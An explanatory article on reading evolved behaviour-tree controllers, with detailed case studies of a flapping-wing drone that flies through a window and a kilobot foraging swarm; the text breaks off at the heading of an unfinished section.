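# Interpreting evolved robot controllers by reading their behaviour trees

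## Behaviour trees and how evolution builds them

Evolutionary robotics produces robot controllers through a search modelled on natural selection. A controller is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. An engineer chooses a task and a way to score it instead of writing the controller. A computer then generates random controllers, tests them, recombines the better ones, and repeats the testing and recombining for many generations. The resulting controller may do the task well and still puzzle the people who ran the search, because nobody chose its parts for a reason.

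Most of this work has used artificial neural networks as controllers, which are awkward to adjust by hand. In *Behaviour Trees for Evolutionary Robotics*, Scheper, Tijmons and colleagues (2014) evolved a behaviour tree instead and, by their own account, were the first to put an evolved tree on a real robot. A behaviour tree is a branching controller whose leaves test or act on the world and whose inner nodes determine which leaves run. The format comes from computer games, where programmers used it to control non-player characters. Two groups independently proposed it for robots in 2012, according to *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Iovino, Scukins and colleagues, 2020), and it has since become one of the most common ways of organising a robot's behaviour.

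Each node in a behaviour tree has a plain meaning, so a person can in principle follow an evolved tree branch by branch and state what the robot will do. Doing this requires some knowledge of how a tree runs and how the evolutionary search placed its nodes.

### What happens in one tick

A behaviour tree runs in evaluations called ticks, which start at the root at a fixed rate, often around ten times a second. Each tick passes down to whichever children the inner nodes select. Every node that receives the tick returns success, failure or running to its parent, where running means that the node has started something but not finished it. In *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, Colledanchise and Ögren (2017) set out the classical rules for each kind of node.

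Each leaf is either a condition or an action. A condition tests a proposition, such as whether the nearest object is less than 20 cm away, and returns success or failure at once. An action issues a command. It returns running while the command is under way, success when the command completes, and failure if it cannot complete.

One type of inner node, the sequence, runs its children from left to right, stops at the first that does not succeed, and returns that child's value. It returns success only if every child succeeds. A selector also works from left to right but stops at the first child that does not fail, so its children form a list of options in order of priority. Many roboticists, including Colledanchise and Ögren, call it a fallback. A decorator has a single child and alters its return value or limits when it may run. One common decorator swaps success and failure. Another returns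 failure without running its child once the child has failed a fixed number of times. A parallel node ticks all its children and succeeds when a set number of them do.

The tree reads sensors and sets motors through a blackboard, a set of named registers that every node can access. Scheper and colleagues' blackboard had five. Four held the results of image processing, such as the position of a window in the camera image, and the fifth held the rudder setting. The flight software filled the first four before each tick and read the rudder value afterwards. The list of registers is a good place to start interpreting such a tree, because only those four inputs could affect its choice of rudder setting. Interpretation is harder when a tree can write a value into a register and read it back later, because the cause of an action may be a value that another node wrote several ticks earlier. Scheper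 and colleagues proposed using registers this way to add memory, though their own tree did not do so.

Here is a small invented tree for a wheeled robot. Its blackboard has one input, the distance to whatever is in front, and two outputs, the left and right motor speeds.

```
selector
├─ sequence
│   ├─ condition: distance < 20 cm
│   └─ action: turn right through 90°
└─ action: drive forward
```

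The turn takes about a second, or ten ticks, and returns running until it finishes. The drive action sets both motors forward and returns success immediately.

Suppose a table leg stands 12 cm ahead at the first tick. The selector ticks its first child, the sequence, and the sequence ticks the condition. Since 12 is less than 20, the condition returns success and the sequence moves on to the turn. The turn starts and returns running, so the sequence also returns running, and the selector stops without ticking the drive action.

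By the second tick the robot has swung a few degrees, and the sensor points past the table leg and reads 35 cm. The condition now returns failure, so the sequence also returns failure without ticking the turn, and the selector goes on to its second child. The robot drives forward after about a tenth of the turn and, if it is wide, clips the table leg.

Roboticists praise behaviour trees as reactive because of this constant rechecking. The running value makes it possible by letting an action span many ticks while the tree retests the nodes to the action's left at each one. Some implementations leave out running, which Colledanchise and Ögren regard as a serious limitation where the tree waits for each action to finish before it checks anything else. Scheper and colleagues also left it out, but this did little harm because their only action wrote a rudder setting and immediately returned success,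 and the tree reread its inputs ten times a second.

### Nodes with memory

Rechecking sometimes causes problems. In an example from the survey by Iovino and colleagues, a vehicle follows a path of waypoints, and each "go to waypoint" action succeeds when the vehicle is close enough. Once the vehicle leaves the first waypoint for the second, the first action no longer counts as done, so an ordinary sequence sends the vehicle back.

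The usual fix is a sequence with memory, which stores the position of the child that was still running and resumes there at the next tick. In the table-leg example, the second tick would then start at that child instead of the first one.

| Node | Tick 1 (12 cm) | Tick 2 (35 cm), no memory | Tick 2 (35 cm), sequence with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition: distance < 20 cm | success | failure | not ticked |
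| Turn right through 90° | running | not ticked | running |
| Sequence | running | failure | running |
| Drive forward | not ticked | success | not ticked |
| Selector (root) | running | success | running |

With memory, the robot completes its quarter turn whatever the sensor reads in the meantime. The sequence returns success and clears its memory only when the turn is complete, and the next tick then starts with the condition again.

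Memory in the wrong place can be dangerous. Suppose the tree keeps the same leaves and shape, but the drive action returns running until the robot has covered a metre, and the selector at the root has the memory. A robot that starts with a clear view ahead will drive the whole metre without testing the distance again, even if someone puts a box in its way.

*Behavior Trees with Dataflow* (2024) treats memory nodes as shorthand for ordinary nodes plus extra conditions that track which children have finished, so memory adds no new capability. Definitions of memory vary, however, and *BehaVerify* (2022), a paper on checking trees against formal specifications, compares two published ones. In the first, a node loses its memory as soon as any node above it returns success or failure. In the second, it keeps its memory until it finishes. If a more urgent branch interrupts the robot halfway through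 its turn and then succeeds, the sequence restarts from the condition under the first definition and resumes the turn under the second.

Even nodes with the same name can follow different rules. *Execution Semantics of Behavior Trees in Robotic Applications* (2024) matches the node called "Sequence" in the C++ library BehaviorTree.CPP to Colledanchise and Ögren's sequence with memory. Someone who read a tree from that library using the textbook rule for a plain sequence would get the second tick wrong. *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* (2026) finds that the libraries still have no common standard for their inner nodes, so an analyst has to establish which rules a tree ran under before tracing it.

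### One generation of the search

Genetic programming is evolutionary search over programs or trees by selection, crossover and mutation. Behaviour trees suit it because every subtree, from a single leaf to half the controller, receives a tick and returns a value in the same way. *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (2022) points out that the search can therefore replace any subtree with another and the result will still run. The new tree may not do anything sensible, but its low score will then make it less likely to be selected.

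Scheper and colleagues began their search with 100 random trees. The program built each tree downwards from the root, choosing with equal probability among inner nodes, conditions and actions. It gave every inner node six children, up to a depth of six levels, and the resulting trees averaged about 5,000 nodes. Other searches start with very short trees and lengthen them, as Iovino, Styrud and colleagues (2020) did in *Learning Behavior Trees with Genetic Programming in Unpredictable Environments*.

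The program then runs each tree in a simulated robot and computes its fitness, the number used to rank controllers. A tree could score well on a single run by luck, so Scheper and colleagues ran every tree six times from different starting positions. That comes to about 90,000 simulated flights over the full 150 generations. Researchers rarely score trees on real robots because it would take so many runs. Even simulation can be too slow. When Iovino, Styrud and colleagues tried to use a detailed physics simulator to evolve a tree for fetching and placing a cube, the search needed more than a month on a powerful gaming computer. They replaced the simulator with a simple table of states and outcomes, and the same search took minutes.

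Their fitness was the negative of a cost, to which they added rewards for picking up and placing the cube:

*C* = *αs*² + *βb* + *γT* + *δP*

Here *s* stands for the distances that should shrink (from cube to goal and from robot to cube, plus the error in the robot's estimate of its own position), *b* for the number of nodes in the tree, *T* for the time taken and *P* for the estimated probability that the actions fail. The Greek letters are weights that the researchers chose. The distances help guide the search, because a pass-or-fail score would be the same for nearly every early tree and would give the search little guidance.

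The program then selects parents. In Scheper and colleagues' version it draws six trees at random and, broadly, takes the best of the six, a procedure called a tournament. A mediocre tree can win a weak tournament, and this is deliberate, since it may contain a useful subtree. Colledanchise and Ögren describe another method that ranks the whole population and gives the tree in place *k* a probability of survival of

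*p*ₖ = (1 − *P*꜀)ᵏ⁻¹ *P*꜀

where *P*꜀ is the probability for the top tree, and the last tree receives whatever probability remains. With *P*꜀ at 0.3, the second tree gets 0.21 and the third about 0.15.

Crossover picks a node in each of two parent trees and swaps the subtrees rooted there. For example, it might swap the drive action in the table-leg tree with a sequence from another tree that stops the robot if there is a bright light ahead. One child then turns away from obstacles and stops at lights, but has no action for an open, dark floor. The other child has a drive action in place of the light sequence. Most such swaps make the controller worse, and the search depends on the few that improve it.

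Mutation alters a single tree. Scheper and colleagues used a milder form that gives a leaf new settings, so that the threshold of 20 cm might become 45 cm, and a stronger form that replaces a whole subtree with a random one. Iovino, Styrud and colleagues instead changed, added or deleted individual nodes. They also filled a tenth of each new generation with the best trees already found, so that unlucky swaps could not eliminate them. The new population then goes back to the simulator for scoring.

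### Nodes that do nothing

Nothing in this cycle requires a node to be useful. Suppose that mutation adds the light test to the far right of the table-leg tree:

```
selector
├─ sequence
│   ├─ condition: distance < 20 cm
│   └─ action: turn right through 90°
├─ action: drive forward
└─ sequence
    ├─ condition: light ahead
    └─ action: stop
```

The drive action always returns success, so the selector never reaches the last sequence or its two leaves, whatever the sensors read. Someone who skimmed the leaves would wrongly report that the robot stops at lights.

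These three nodes are redundant because removing them does not change what the robot does. Other redundant nodes do run but have no effect, such as an action that sets the left motor just before another action in the same tick sets it again. Fitness measures what the robot did, so a tree scores the same with or without redundant nodes, and selection on that score does not favour the tree without them. Crossover copies these nodes into the next generation along with the others. The resulting growth in tree size without a gain in fitness is called bloat. Redundancy can also be temporary. If a later mutation deletes the drive action, the robot will begin stopping at lights.

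Researchers who want a readable tree therefore make the search favour smaller trees. In their selection tournament, Scheper and colleagues ranked the smaller of two equally fit trees higher, and made the runner-up the parent if it was smaller than the winner. The second rule sometimes discards the better controller. Average tree size rose from 5,000 nodes to 7,000, then fell to around 1,000 by generation 50 and ended below 150. The best tree in the last generation had 32 nodes, 24 of them redundant.

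Another option is to penalise size in the fitness function itself, as the term *βb* does in the formula above. Iovino, Styrud and colleagues subtract half a point per node and award 100 points for placing the cube. It would take 200 useless nodes to cancel that reward, so the penalty mostly matters between trees that do the job about equally well.

They also ruled out some arrangements in advance, including two identical conditions side by side and a condition as the last child of any subtree, because they judged that none of these could affect what the tree does. This seems too strong for the last child, since a condition at the end of a sequence can make the sequence fail, and a selector above it will then try its next option. Whether a node matters depends on what sits above it, which is a good reason to have formal rules for removing nodes rather than judging by eye. Some searches go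 further and use a grammar that specifies which trees may exist.

The remaining approach is to let the tree grow and prune it afterwards. *Learning of Behavior Trees for Autonomous Agents* (2015) describes a procedure that removes one subtree at a time, runs the tree again, and restores the subtree only if fitness has dropped. This is simple and works on any tree, but it only tests whether a subtree contributes to fitness in the test environment, which is weaker than testing whether it is redundant. For example, if the test arena has no stairs, removing a branch that backs the robot away from a staircase doesn't lower fitness, so the procedure deletes it. The shorter tree behaves the same as the original in the arena, but it no longer backs the robot away from stairs in a house.

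### What the score leaves out

The same difficulty affects the move from simulation to hardware, where the difference in a controller's performance is called the reality gap. Every simulator models something inaccurately, such as wheel grip or motor delay, and a search that tries thousands of controllers tends to find those that exploit the error. Scheper and colleagues note that adding enough random noise to the simulation can discourage this, but requires many more runs.

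The gap between simulation and reality can change which method performs better. Iovino, Scukins and colleagues report a comparison on a task in which a swarm of small robots had to gather in one area. Evolved neural networks did better in simulation than a method that assembled small behaviour trees from ready-made parts, but the trees did better on the real robots.

Swarms add the complication of emergent behaviour, which is group behaviour that arises from interactions between robots and is not written in any one robot's controller. If twenty copies of the table-leg robot share an arena, each becomes an obstacle to the others, so they will tend to veer away from one another even though the tree has no node for keeping apart. Engineers find it hard to work backwards from the group behaviour they want to rules for a single robot, so they often turn to evolution. In *Evolving behaviour trees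 for swarm robotics*, Jones, Studley and colleagues point out that it is hard to predict what a swarm will do when nobody understands the evolved controller. They chose behaviour trees for that reason. In the later *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors*, Jones, Winfield and colleagues (2019) wanted a user to be able to question, explain and improve an evolved controller.

Fitness measures only how well a controller did in the runs that produced the score. Suppose two evolved controllers each bring a robot back to its charging station in 90 runs out of 100. One follows the wall until it arrives, and the other heads for a lamp that happens to hang above the station. They have the same score, but their scores would differ if somebody moved the lamp. An analyst has to read the nodes of each tree to find out how the controller works and under what conditions it will fail.

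## A flapping-wing drone that flies through a window

The DelFly Explorer is a 20-gram drone with flapping wings 28 cm across and two tiny cameras. Scheper and colleagues gave it the task of finding an open window in a square room and flying through it, using only its own cameras and processor. They released the study as a preprint in 2014, and the journal *Artificial Life* published it as *Behavior Trees for Evolutionary Robotics* in 2016.

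The team pruned the evolved tree, worked out how it steered the drone, and used that interpretation to repair the tree when it failed on the real drone. Scheper's June 2014 master's thesis, which contains an early version of the paper, also lists every node with its threshold, so anyone can check the published interpretation against the tree.

### The task and the score

The simulated room was 8 m square, with a window 0.8 m wide in the middle of one wall and an identical room behind it. The drone flew at a constant height and a constant 0.5 m/s, so the tree only had to control its steering.

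Onboard software compares the pictures from the two cameras and measures how far each feature shifts between them. This shift, called disparity, is large for near objects and small for distant ones. A window shows up as a patch of low disparity with higher disparity around it. The four sensor registers on the blackboard hold:

- the window's horizontal position in the image
- the window response, a score for how closely part of the image resembles a window, where a lower number means more certainty
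- the total disparity, which rises as the drone nears a wall
- the difference in disparity between the left and right halves of the image, which indicates which side is closer

Each condition compares one of these numbers with a threshold. The tree's only output is the rudder setting, which runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right).

Scheper and colleagues scored each simulated flight as follows:

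*F* = 1 if the drone flies through the window

*F* = 1 / (1 + 3|**e**|) otherwise

Here |**e**| is the distance in metres between the drone and the centre of the window when the run ends. A run ends when the drone crashes, gets through the window or has flown for 100 seconds. A drone that crashes 4 m from the centre scores 0.08, and one that crashes 1 m away scores 0.25. A drone that clips the frame 0.4 m from the centre scores 0.45, less than half the score for getting through.

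Scheper's thesis explains why simpler scores did not work. A pass-or-fail score gave the search too little guidance. A score based on the closest approach could rank a drone that flew past the window above one that crashed while trying to enter it. A score based only on the distance at the end of the run hardly distinguished hitting the frame from getting through.

When the team drew new starting positions in every generation, a higher score could come from an easier start rather than a better tree. They therefore replaced a starting position only after the best four trees had all succeeded from it.

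### From 32 nodes to 8

Scheper pruned the best tree of the last generation, with its 32 nodes, in two stages. The first stage used three rules that look only at neighbouring nodes: delete anything to the right of an action in a selector, keep only the last of several rudder settings in a row, and replace an inner node that has a single child with that child. These rules removed 18 nodes and left 14:

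```
selector
├─ sequence
│   ├─ action: set rudder to 0.2
│   ├─ selector
│   │   ├─ condition: total disparity > 308
│   │   └─ action: set rudder to −0.7
│   ├─ action: set rudder to −0.5
│   └─ sequence
│       ├─ action: set rudder to 0.2
│       └─ condition: total disparity < 132
└─ sequence
    ├─ action: set rudder to 1
    ├─ condition: window response < 69
    └─ action: set rudder to −0.4
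```

The original 32 nodes included tests of all four sensor registers, but the tests of the window's position and of the left-right difference were among the nodes that could never run. The drone therefore does not steer by where the window sits in the image, although the unpruned tree makes it look as if it does.

The second stage required following values through the tree. Take the inner selector. If the total disparity is above 308, the selector returns success without touching the rudder. If it is not, the action sets the rudder to −0.7 and also returns success. Either way the outer sequence carries on to its next action, which sets the rudder to −0.5. The selector and its two leaves therefore have no effect, and neither does the 0.2 before them. The −0.5 is redundant too, because the next action to run replaces it with 0.2. Finally, the two leaves of the inner sequence can sit directly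 in the outer one. Eight nodes remain:

```
selector
├─ sequence
│   ├─ action: set rudder to 0.2
│   └─ condition: total disparity < 132
└─ sequence
    ├─ action: set rudder to 1
    ├─ condition: window response < 69
    └─ action: set rudder to −0.4
```

This argument holds for every combination of sensor readings, so it is stronger than deleting a subtree and checking that fitness stays the same, which only covers the situations that came up in the test. The 32-node tree and the 8-node tree will steer identically in any room, since the flight software reads the rudder setting only after the tick has finished. Scheper thought a program could easily apply the neighbour rules but that the second stage would need something more advanced. Later work on robot swarms automated the reduction.

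Scheper also noticed that reversing the disparity test would allow the two sequences to merge, leaving seven nodes, but judged the change too invasive. After the merge, the root selector would have only one child and could also be removed, leaving one sequence of five leaves. That sequence would set a slight right turn, change it to a hard right turn if something is near, and change that to a moderate left turn if a window is also in view.

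### How three turns find a window

The eight-node tree first sets the rudder, then tests whether to overwrite that setting. A failed condition leaves the earlier setting in place. The tree has only three possible outcomes.

| Total disparity | Window response | Rudder settings written, in order | Resulting turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 132 | not tested | 0.2 | slight right |
| 132 or more | 69 or more (no window) | 0.2, then 1 | hard right |
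| 132 or more | below 69 (window) | 0.2, then 1, then −0.4 | moderate left |

Scheper and colleagues describe the same three sub-behaviours: a slight right turn by default, a hard right turn to avoid walls, and a moderate left turn when the drone detects a window. Their description of the left turn is a little too broad, because the tree tests for a window only when the total disparity is high. A drone with plenty of space ahead keeps turning gently right even if the window is in plain view. The disparity threshold therefore sets both the distance at which the drone starts avoiding walls and the distance at which it starts responding to windows.

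The size of the turns helps explain how the three work together. In the simulator, full rudder turns the drone in a circle of radius 1.25 m. The turn rate is proportional to the rudder, so the slight right turn has a radius of about 6 m and the moderate left turn about 3 m. A circle 6 m in radius does not fit in a room 8 m wide, so the default turn soon brings the drone towards a wall.

About 4 m from the wall, roughly in the middle of the room, the total disparity reaches the threshold and the rudder goes hard right. The drone loops round near the centre while its cameras sweep along the walls. When the window comes into view, the rudder switches to moderate left, which stops the sweep and takes the drone towards the opening. If the window leaves view, the hard right turn resumes and may bring it back into view. In the flight paths that Scheper and colleagues plotted, the drone approaches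 from about the centre of the room with closely coordinated left and right turns, and usually enters from the left side of the window at an angle.

Most of the aiming happens before the drone detects the window. The drone turns at a fixed distance from every wall, so it reaches roughly the same place each time, and from there a fixed left turn usually takes it through the window. The simulated rudder took 2.2 seconds to respond, during which the drone covered more than a metre, so the strategy also depends on timing.

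For comparison, the team designed a tree by hand. It probably has 22 nodes, the number given in the paper's text and found in a listing with the same structure in the thesis, although a table in the paper gives 26. The tree steers the drone to keep the window in the centre of the image, flies it straight when there is space ahead, and turns it away from the closer side when it nears a wall. Very close to a wall, the drone holds the turn it has already begun.

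Each tree controlled the simulated drone from the same 250 random starting positions. The evolved tree succeeded in 88% of flights (about 220) and the hand-designed one in 82% (about 205). If the two sets of flights were independent, equally good trees would show a gap this large about 6% of the time. The evolved tree was probably slightly better in this room.

The evolved tree did worse on measures that did not affect its fitness score. Its successful flights took 40 seconds on average against 32, entered at 34° from the perpendicular against 21°, and passed 15 cm from the centre of the window against 8 cm. The drone's wings are 28 cm across, so even when flying straight through, it has to stay within 26 cm of the centre to avoid the frame. The evolved tree therefore left much less room for error.

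### What the reading implied about failures

The tree never uses the window's position in the image. Scheper and colleagues use a failed simulated flight to show that the drone can therefore drift to one side, lose sight of the window, and start its hard right turn too close to the wall to avoid a crash. This reading of the tree explains a failure they had already seen, which is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, but the later real flights gave it some support. In several failed flights, the drone began its approach from farther away than usual, its left and right turns became uncoordinated, and it hit the edge of the window.

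The evolved tree also always turns the drone right near a wall. With the hand-designed tree, the drone can turn away from a wall on its left, meet another on its right, turn back and hit the first wall. A drone that only turns one way cannot get caught between opposite turns like this. In Scheper's preliminary experiment with a simulated wheeled robot, the evolved trees also typically settled on one turning direction.

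Turning at a fixed distance from the walls lines the drone up with the window only if the window is in the right place relative to the walls. Scheper and colleagues concluded that the strategy was fitted to square rooms with a centred window, and would have more difficulty if the window moved or the room changed size. They did not test this in the paper, and the flight tests could not have done so because the real room was also square with a window in the middle of a wall. However, Scheper's thesis reports several extra simulations, including one in a room twice as long.

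| Simulated conditions | Evolved tree | Hand-designed tree |
|---|---|---|
| Original room | 88% | 82% |
| Drafts of up to 0.14 m/s | 68% | 76% |
| Twice as many ticks per second | 75% | 87% |
| Room of 8 m by 16 m | 31% | 8% |

The evolved tree did far worse in the long room, as the reading implied. But the hand-designed tree fell even further, from 82% to 8%, and nobody had evolved it to suit a square room. The long room seems to make the task harder for any tree with these sensors, so the result does not isolate the weakness Scheper and colleagues had in mind. Moving the window off centre in the original room would have isolated it much better, because that would not change the room's size or shape. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports such a test.

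The results for drafts and tick rate fit the reading better. A strategy that relies on well-timed turns and clears the window by a narrow margin should do worse when air pushes the drone sideways or when the tree updates the rudder at a different rate. The evolved tree lost 20 points with drafts and 13 with faster ticks. The hand-designed tree, which corrects its course using the window's position, lost 6 with drafts and gained 5 with faster ticks. The thesis gives the starting rate as five ticks a second, but the paper gives ten.

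Scheper also kept the hand-designed structure and let evolution change only its thresholds and rudder settings. After ten generations this tree succeeded in 94% of flights, more than either of the others. Its default had changed from flying straight to turning hard right, and the branch for holding a turn had a threshold so high that it never ran. The drone still turned both ways to avoid walls, though it probably met fewer of them because it was already circling in open space. The eight-node tree was easy to read because it was small, but a larger tree that used the window's position could fly better.

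### Retuning the tree for the real drone

The real test room was 5 m square, with newspapers draped over the walls to add texture for the cameras. A person kept the drone at the height of the window because turning reduced its thrust. The real tests differed from the simulation in several other ways.

| | Simulation | Real drone |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest turning radius | 1.25 m | 0.5 m |
| Response time of the controls | 2.2 s | under 1 s |
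| Left and right turns | equally strong | right turns stronger |
| Ticks per second | 10 (5 in the thesis) | about 12 |
| Air | still | drafts near the window |

Neither tree could get the drone through the window at first. Guido de Croon, one of the paper's authors, recalled in Robohub's *Evolutionary Approaches for Flying Robots with Guido De Croon* (2016) that the drone crashed into the wall on its first few flights. The team could see which part of the tree was active at the time, so they knew what to adjust.

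Scheper and colleagues first adjusted only the last part of the flight, since success depended on getting through the window. When this did not work, they concluded that the approach to the window depended on the earlier wall avoidance, which no longer put the drone in the right place. They then tried to make each sub-behaviour match its simulated form, one at a time.

They flew the drone's cameras around the room and found that the window response never fell below 69, so the left turn could never happen. They raised the threshold until the window triggered the turn and other parts of the room were unlikely to. In simulation, the hard right turn began about 4 m from the wall of an 8 m room, so they changed the disparity threshold to make it begin about 2.5 m from the wall of the real 5 m room. They also scaled down the rudder settings so that the real drone's turns would be as wide as the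 simulated ones.

These changes reproduced the simulated manoeuvre closely enough for the drone to start getting through the window, but not exactly. The team shrank the turning distance in proportion to the room but restored the turn itself to its original size, so the loop took up a larger share of the floor than in simulation.

The failed attempt to tune the approach is some of the best evidence in the study that reading the tree is useful. Someone who knew only the score would probably work on the part of the flight where the drone missed. The tree's structure suggests why that was not enough. The window test runs only after the disparity test has failed, so the wall threshold also determines where the approach can begin.

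Tuning took about three flights of three minutes each for the evolved tree and eight for the hand-designed one. The thesis shows that this was not a fair test of whether the evolved tree's smaller size made it easier to tune. The team tuned the hand-designed tree first and carried its wall-avoidance changes over to the evolved tree before flying it, so they had fewer values left to find.

The study also did not include a comparison without reading the tree. Nobody gave a second engineer the same number of flights to adjust the eight nodes by trial and error, or tried to retune an evolved neural network on the same drone. With two thresholds and three rudder settings, trial and error might eventually have worked. The study shows that reading the tree was enough to guide a quick repair by people who had built the system.

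### Fourteen flights against twelve

After tuning, Scheper and colleagues flew each tree 26 times from random positions. The evolved tree succeeded in 14 flights (54%) and the hand-designed tree in 12 (46%), which is consistent with the failure counts in Scheper's thesis.

| Outcome | Evolved tree | Hand-designed tree |
|---|---|---|
| Flew through the window | 14 | 12 |
| Hit the right edge of the window | 5 | 8 |
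| Hit the left edge of the window | 7 | 2 |
| Hit a wall elsewhere | 0 | 4 |

A difference of two flights is far too small to rank the trees. If both trees were equally good and 26 of the 52 flights succeeded, a gap of at least two flights would appear by chance about 78% of the time. A rough 95% interval for the difference in success rate runs from the evolved tree being 19 percentage points worse to it being 35 points better. Scheper and colleagues say that the relative difference between the trees carried over from simulation, but the flights cannot support that claim.

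The evidence that tuning helped is much stronger. The thesis gives no count of the flights before tuning but describes their success rate as almost nil, and after tuning the evolved tree succeeded in 14 of 26 flights. That is still well below its 88% success rate in simulation.

The way the drone flew gives better evidence that the tuning restored the original strategy. With the evolved tree, the drone entered the window at an average angle of 37° in reality and 34° in simulation. With the hand-designed tree, the averages were 16° and 21°. The evolved tree again took longer, and its flight paths were tightly grouped, with the same left and right turns from flight to flight. In simulation the drone had passed much closer to the centre of the window with the hand-designed tree, but in the real flights it averaged 12 cm away with both trees, perhaps because drafts pushed it off course.

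The four crashes into walls also bear on the reading. According to the paper, the drone got caught in a corner on four flights with the hand-designed tree and on none with the evolved tree. If the trees were equally prone to this failure, four against none would happen by chance about 11% of the time, so the count alone proves little. It is more convincing given that the simulation had already produced the same failure and that the structure of the trees explains why only one of them should fail this way.

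All 12 failures of the evolved tree were collisions with the edge of the window. Either drafts or a failure to correct for the window's position would produce such collisions, and the team did not measure the air flow. De Croon told Robohub that the evolved tree took the drone close to the frame, which was harmless in the simulator's still air, and that real drafts then pushed it into the edge. By May 2016 the group had added wind to the simulation and begun evolving trees again. The new trees set a turn rate instead of moving the control surfaces directly, and a separate controller on the drone worked out how far to move them.

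## A foraging swarm whose tree was simplified by hand

Scheper could simplify the DelFly's tree by following values through a single tick, because every node finished within that tick. Simplifying is harder when actions last longer than a tick and the inner nodes have memory, since two identical tests can then run at different times and return different results. Jones and colleagues evolved a tree of this kind for a swarm of kilobots, which are small, cheap robots that move using two vibrating motors. They presented the study at a robotics symposium in 2016 and published it in 2018. Jones's 2020 doctoral thesis, *Onboard Evolution of Human-Understandable Behaviour Trees for Robot Swarms*, describes the study again and adds some definitions missing from the paper.

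The team simplified the best tree by hand and explained what each part did. They published both versions, along with the rules for the tree's nodes and registers, so readers can check the simplification and the explanation.

### The task and the ten registers

Twenty-five kilobots start in a square grid on a circular nest, 50 mm apart and facing in random directions. A gap 100 mm wide surrounds the nest, and the food region lies beyond the gap. A robot picks up an imaginary item of food by entering the food region and delivers it by entering the nest. All the robots run the same tree, and the swarm has five minutes to deliver as much food as it can.

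A projector marks out the regions in coloured light. A kilobot has a single upward-facing light sensor that cannot distinguish colours, but the projector's spinning colour wheel makes each colour flicker in its own pattern. The robot takes 16 brightness samples in about 8 milliseconds and uses the pattern to work out which region it is in.

Kilobots also have no sensor for direction, so they use infrared messages, with a range of about 100 mm, to estimate how far they are from the food and the nest. A robot at the food or the nest starts a message, and other robots pass it on, adding the length of each hop. A robot that receives several messages about the same place uses the one with the fewest hops.

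The blackboard has ten registers, of which the winning tree made real use of only four.

| Register | What it holds | Use in the winning tree |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | off, left, right or forward | left and forward only |
| Scratchpad | any number the tree stores | read but never written |
| Send signal | whether to send a signal to neighbours | read but never written |
| Received signal | whether a neighbour has sent a signal | none |
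| Food detected | 1 in the food region, otherwise 0 | tested |
| Carrying food | 1 if the robot has an item, otherwise 0 | none |
| Density | how crowded the area is | none |
| Change in density | change since the last update | none |
| Change in food distance | change since the last update | tested |
| Change in nest distance | change since the last update | tested |

The robot updates its registers and ticks the tree twice a second. Every sequence and selector has memory, so when a child returns running, the next tick skips the earlier children and goes straight to it. Jones chose this design because it was the simplest to implement, and expected that not rechecking the earlier children would matter little because the robots were so slow.

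A movement action sets the motors and returns "running", then returns "success" at the next tick. Each action therefore takes half a second. At the speeds used in the simulator, the robot turns about 16° or moves forward 4 mm in that time.

Jones and colleagues scored the swarm by comparing its deliveries with a theoretical maximum:

*F* = *k* × food delivered / (*nvt* / 2*d*)

Here *n* is the number of robots, *v* their speed, *t* the length of the run and *d* the width of the gap. With 25 robots moving at 8 mm/s for 300 seconds across a 100 mm gap, the maximum is 300 items. The swarm could reach it only if every robot shuttled across the gap by the shortest route for the whole run. The factor *k* is 1 for any tree that uses less than three-quarters of the available memory, and falls to 0 as the tree fills the rest.

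### Twenty-five runs and one winner

The team ran the evolutionary search 25 times from scratch. Each search lasted 200 generations of 25 trees, and every new tree controlled the swarm in ten simulations, for a total of 1.1 million simulations across all the searches.

Fitness reached about 0.03, or nine items, after the first generation. The best trees at that point only drove the robots forward. This worked because kilobots pull to one side, so some curved out into the food and back to the nest. The simulator gave each robot its own fixed turning bias, with a standard deviation of 0.06 radians per second. A robot with a bias of that size drives in a circle of about 13 cm radius when its tree commands it to go forward.

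The best tree from all 25 searches scored 0.104 during evolution. It then averaged 0.075 in 200 new simulations and 0.058 in 20 runs on real kilobots. These averages correspond to about 22 items in simulation and 17 in reality, or less than one item per robot.

Jones and colleagues attribute the fall from 0.075 to 0.058 to the reality gap. The larger fall, from 0.104 to 0.075, happened entirely in simulation. It probably reflects luck in the original score, because the search picked the highest of thousands of scores, each from only ten simulations. The three best trees in each generation also passed to the next without being retested, so a lucky score could persist.

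The best trees from two other searches scored 0.087 and 0.085 during evolution. The team does not report retesting these trees, so the tree it analysed may not have been the best.

### From 24 nodes to 18

The winning tree had 24 nodes. The line numbers below match the published listing, and "food change" and "nest change" stand for the changes in distance to the food and to the nest.

```
 1  selector
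 2  ├─ sequence
 3  │   ├─ condition: send signal ≥ food detected
 4  │   └─ action: forward
 5  ├─ sequence
 6  │   ├─ sequence
 7  │   │   ├─ action: left
 8  │   │   ├─ condition: food change ≥ scratchpad
 9  │   │   └─ action: forward
10  │   ├─ condition: food change ≥ scratchpad
11  │   └─ sequence
12  │       ├─ sequence
13  │       │   ├─ sequence
14  │       │   │   ├─ action: left
15  │       │   │   ├─ condition: nest change ≥ nest change
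16  │       │   │   └─ action: forward
17  │       │   ├─ condition: food change ≥ send signal
18  │       │   └─ action: forward
19  │       └─ action: forward
20  └─ sequence
21      ├─ action: left
22      ├─ repeat 5 times
23      │   └─ condition: nest change < −0.05853
24      └─ action: left
```

The scratchpad and send-signal registers appear in four conditions, but no node writes to them, so Jones and colleagues treat both as zero. Line 3 becomes "0 ≥ food detected", which succeeds only when the robot is outside the food region. Lines 8, 10 and 17 become "food change ≥ 0", which succeeds unless the distance to the food has fallen.

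Line 15 checks whether the nest change is greater than or equal to itself. This condition always succeeds, so removing it changes nothing.

The sequences on lines 6, 11, 12 and 13 are inside the sequence on line 5. The children of a nested sequence can move into the outer one, because the leaves still run in the same order and any failure still stops the whole group. Merging these sequences produces a single long one.

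The published reduced tree has 18 nodes:

```
selector
├─ sequence
│   ├─ condition: 0 ≥ food detected
│   └─ action: forward
├─ sequence
│   ├─ action: left
│   ├─ condition: food change ≥ 0
│   ├─ action: forward
│   ├─ action: left
│   ├─ action: forward
│   ├─ condition: food change ≥ 0
│   ├─ action: forward
│   └─ action: forward
└─ sequence
    ├─ action: left
    ├─ repeat 5 times
    │   └─ condition: nest change < −0.05853
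    └─ action: left
```

The memory penalty probably did little to make this tree so readable. Based on the node sizes in the paper, the original 24 nodes take up 119 of the 1,024 bytes set aside for the tree, far below the point where the penalty begins.

### What the three clauses do

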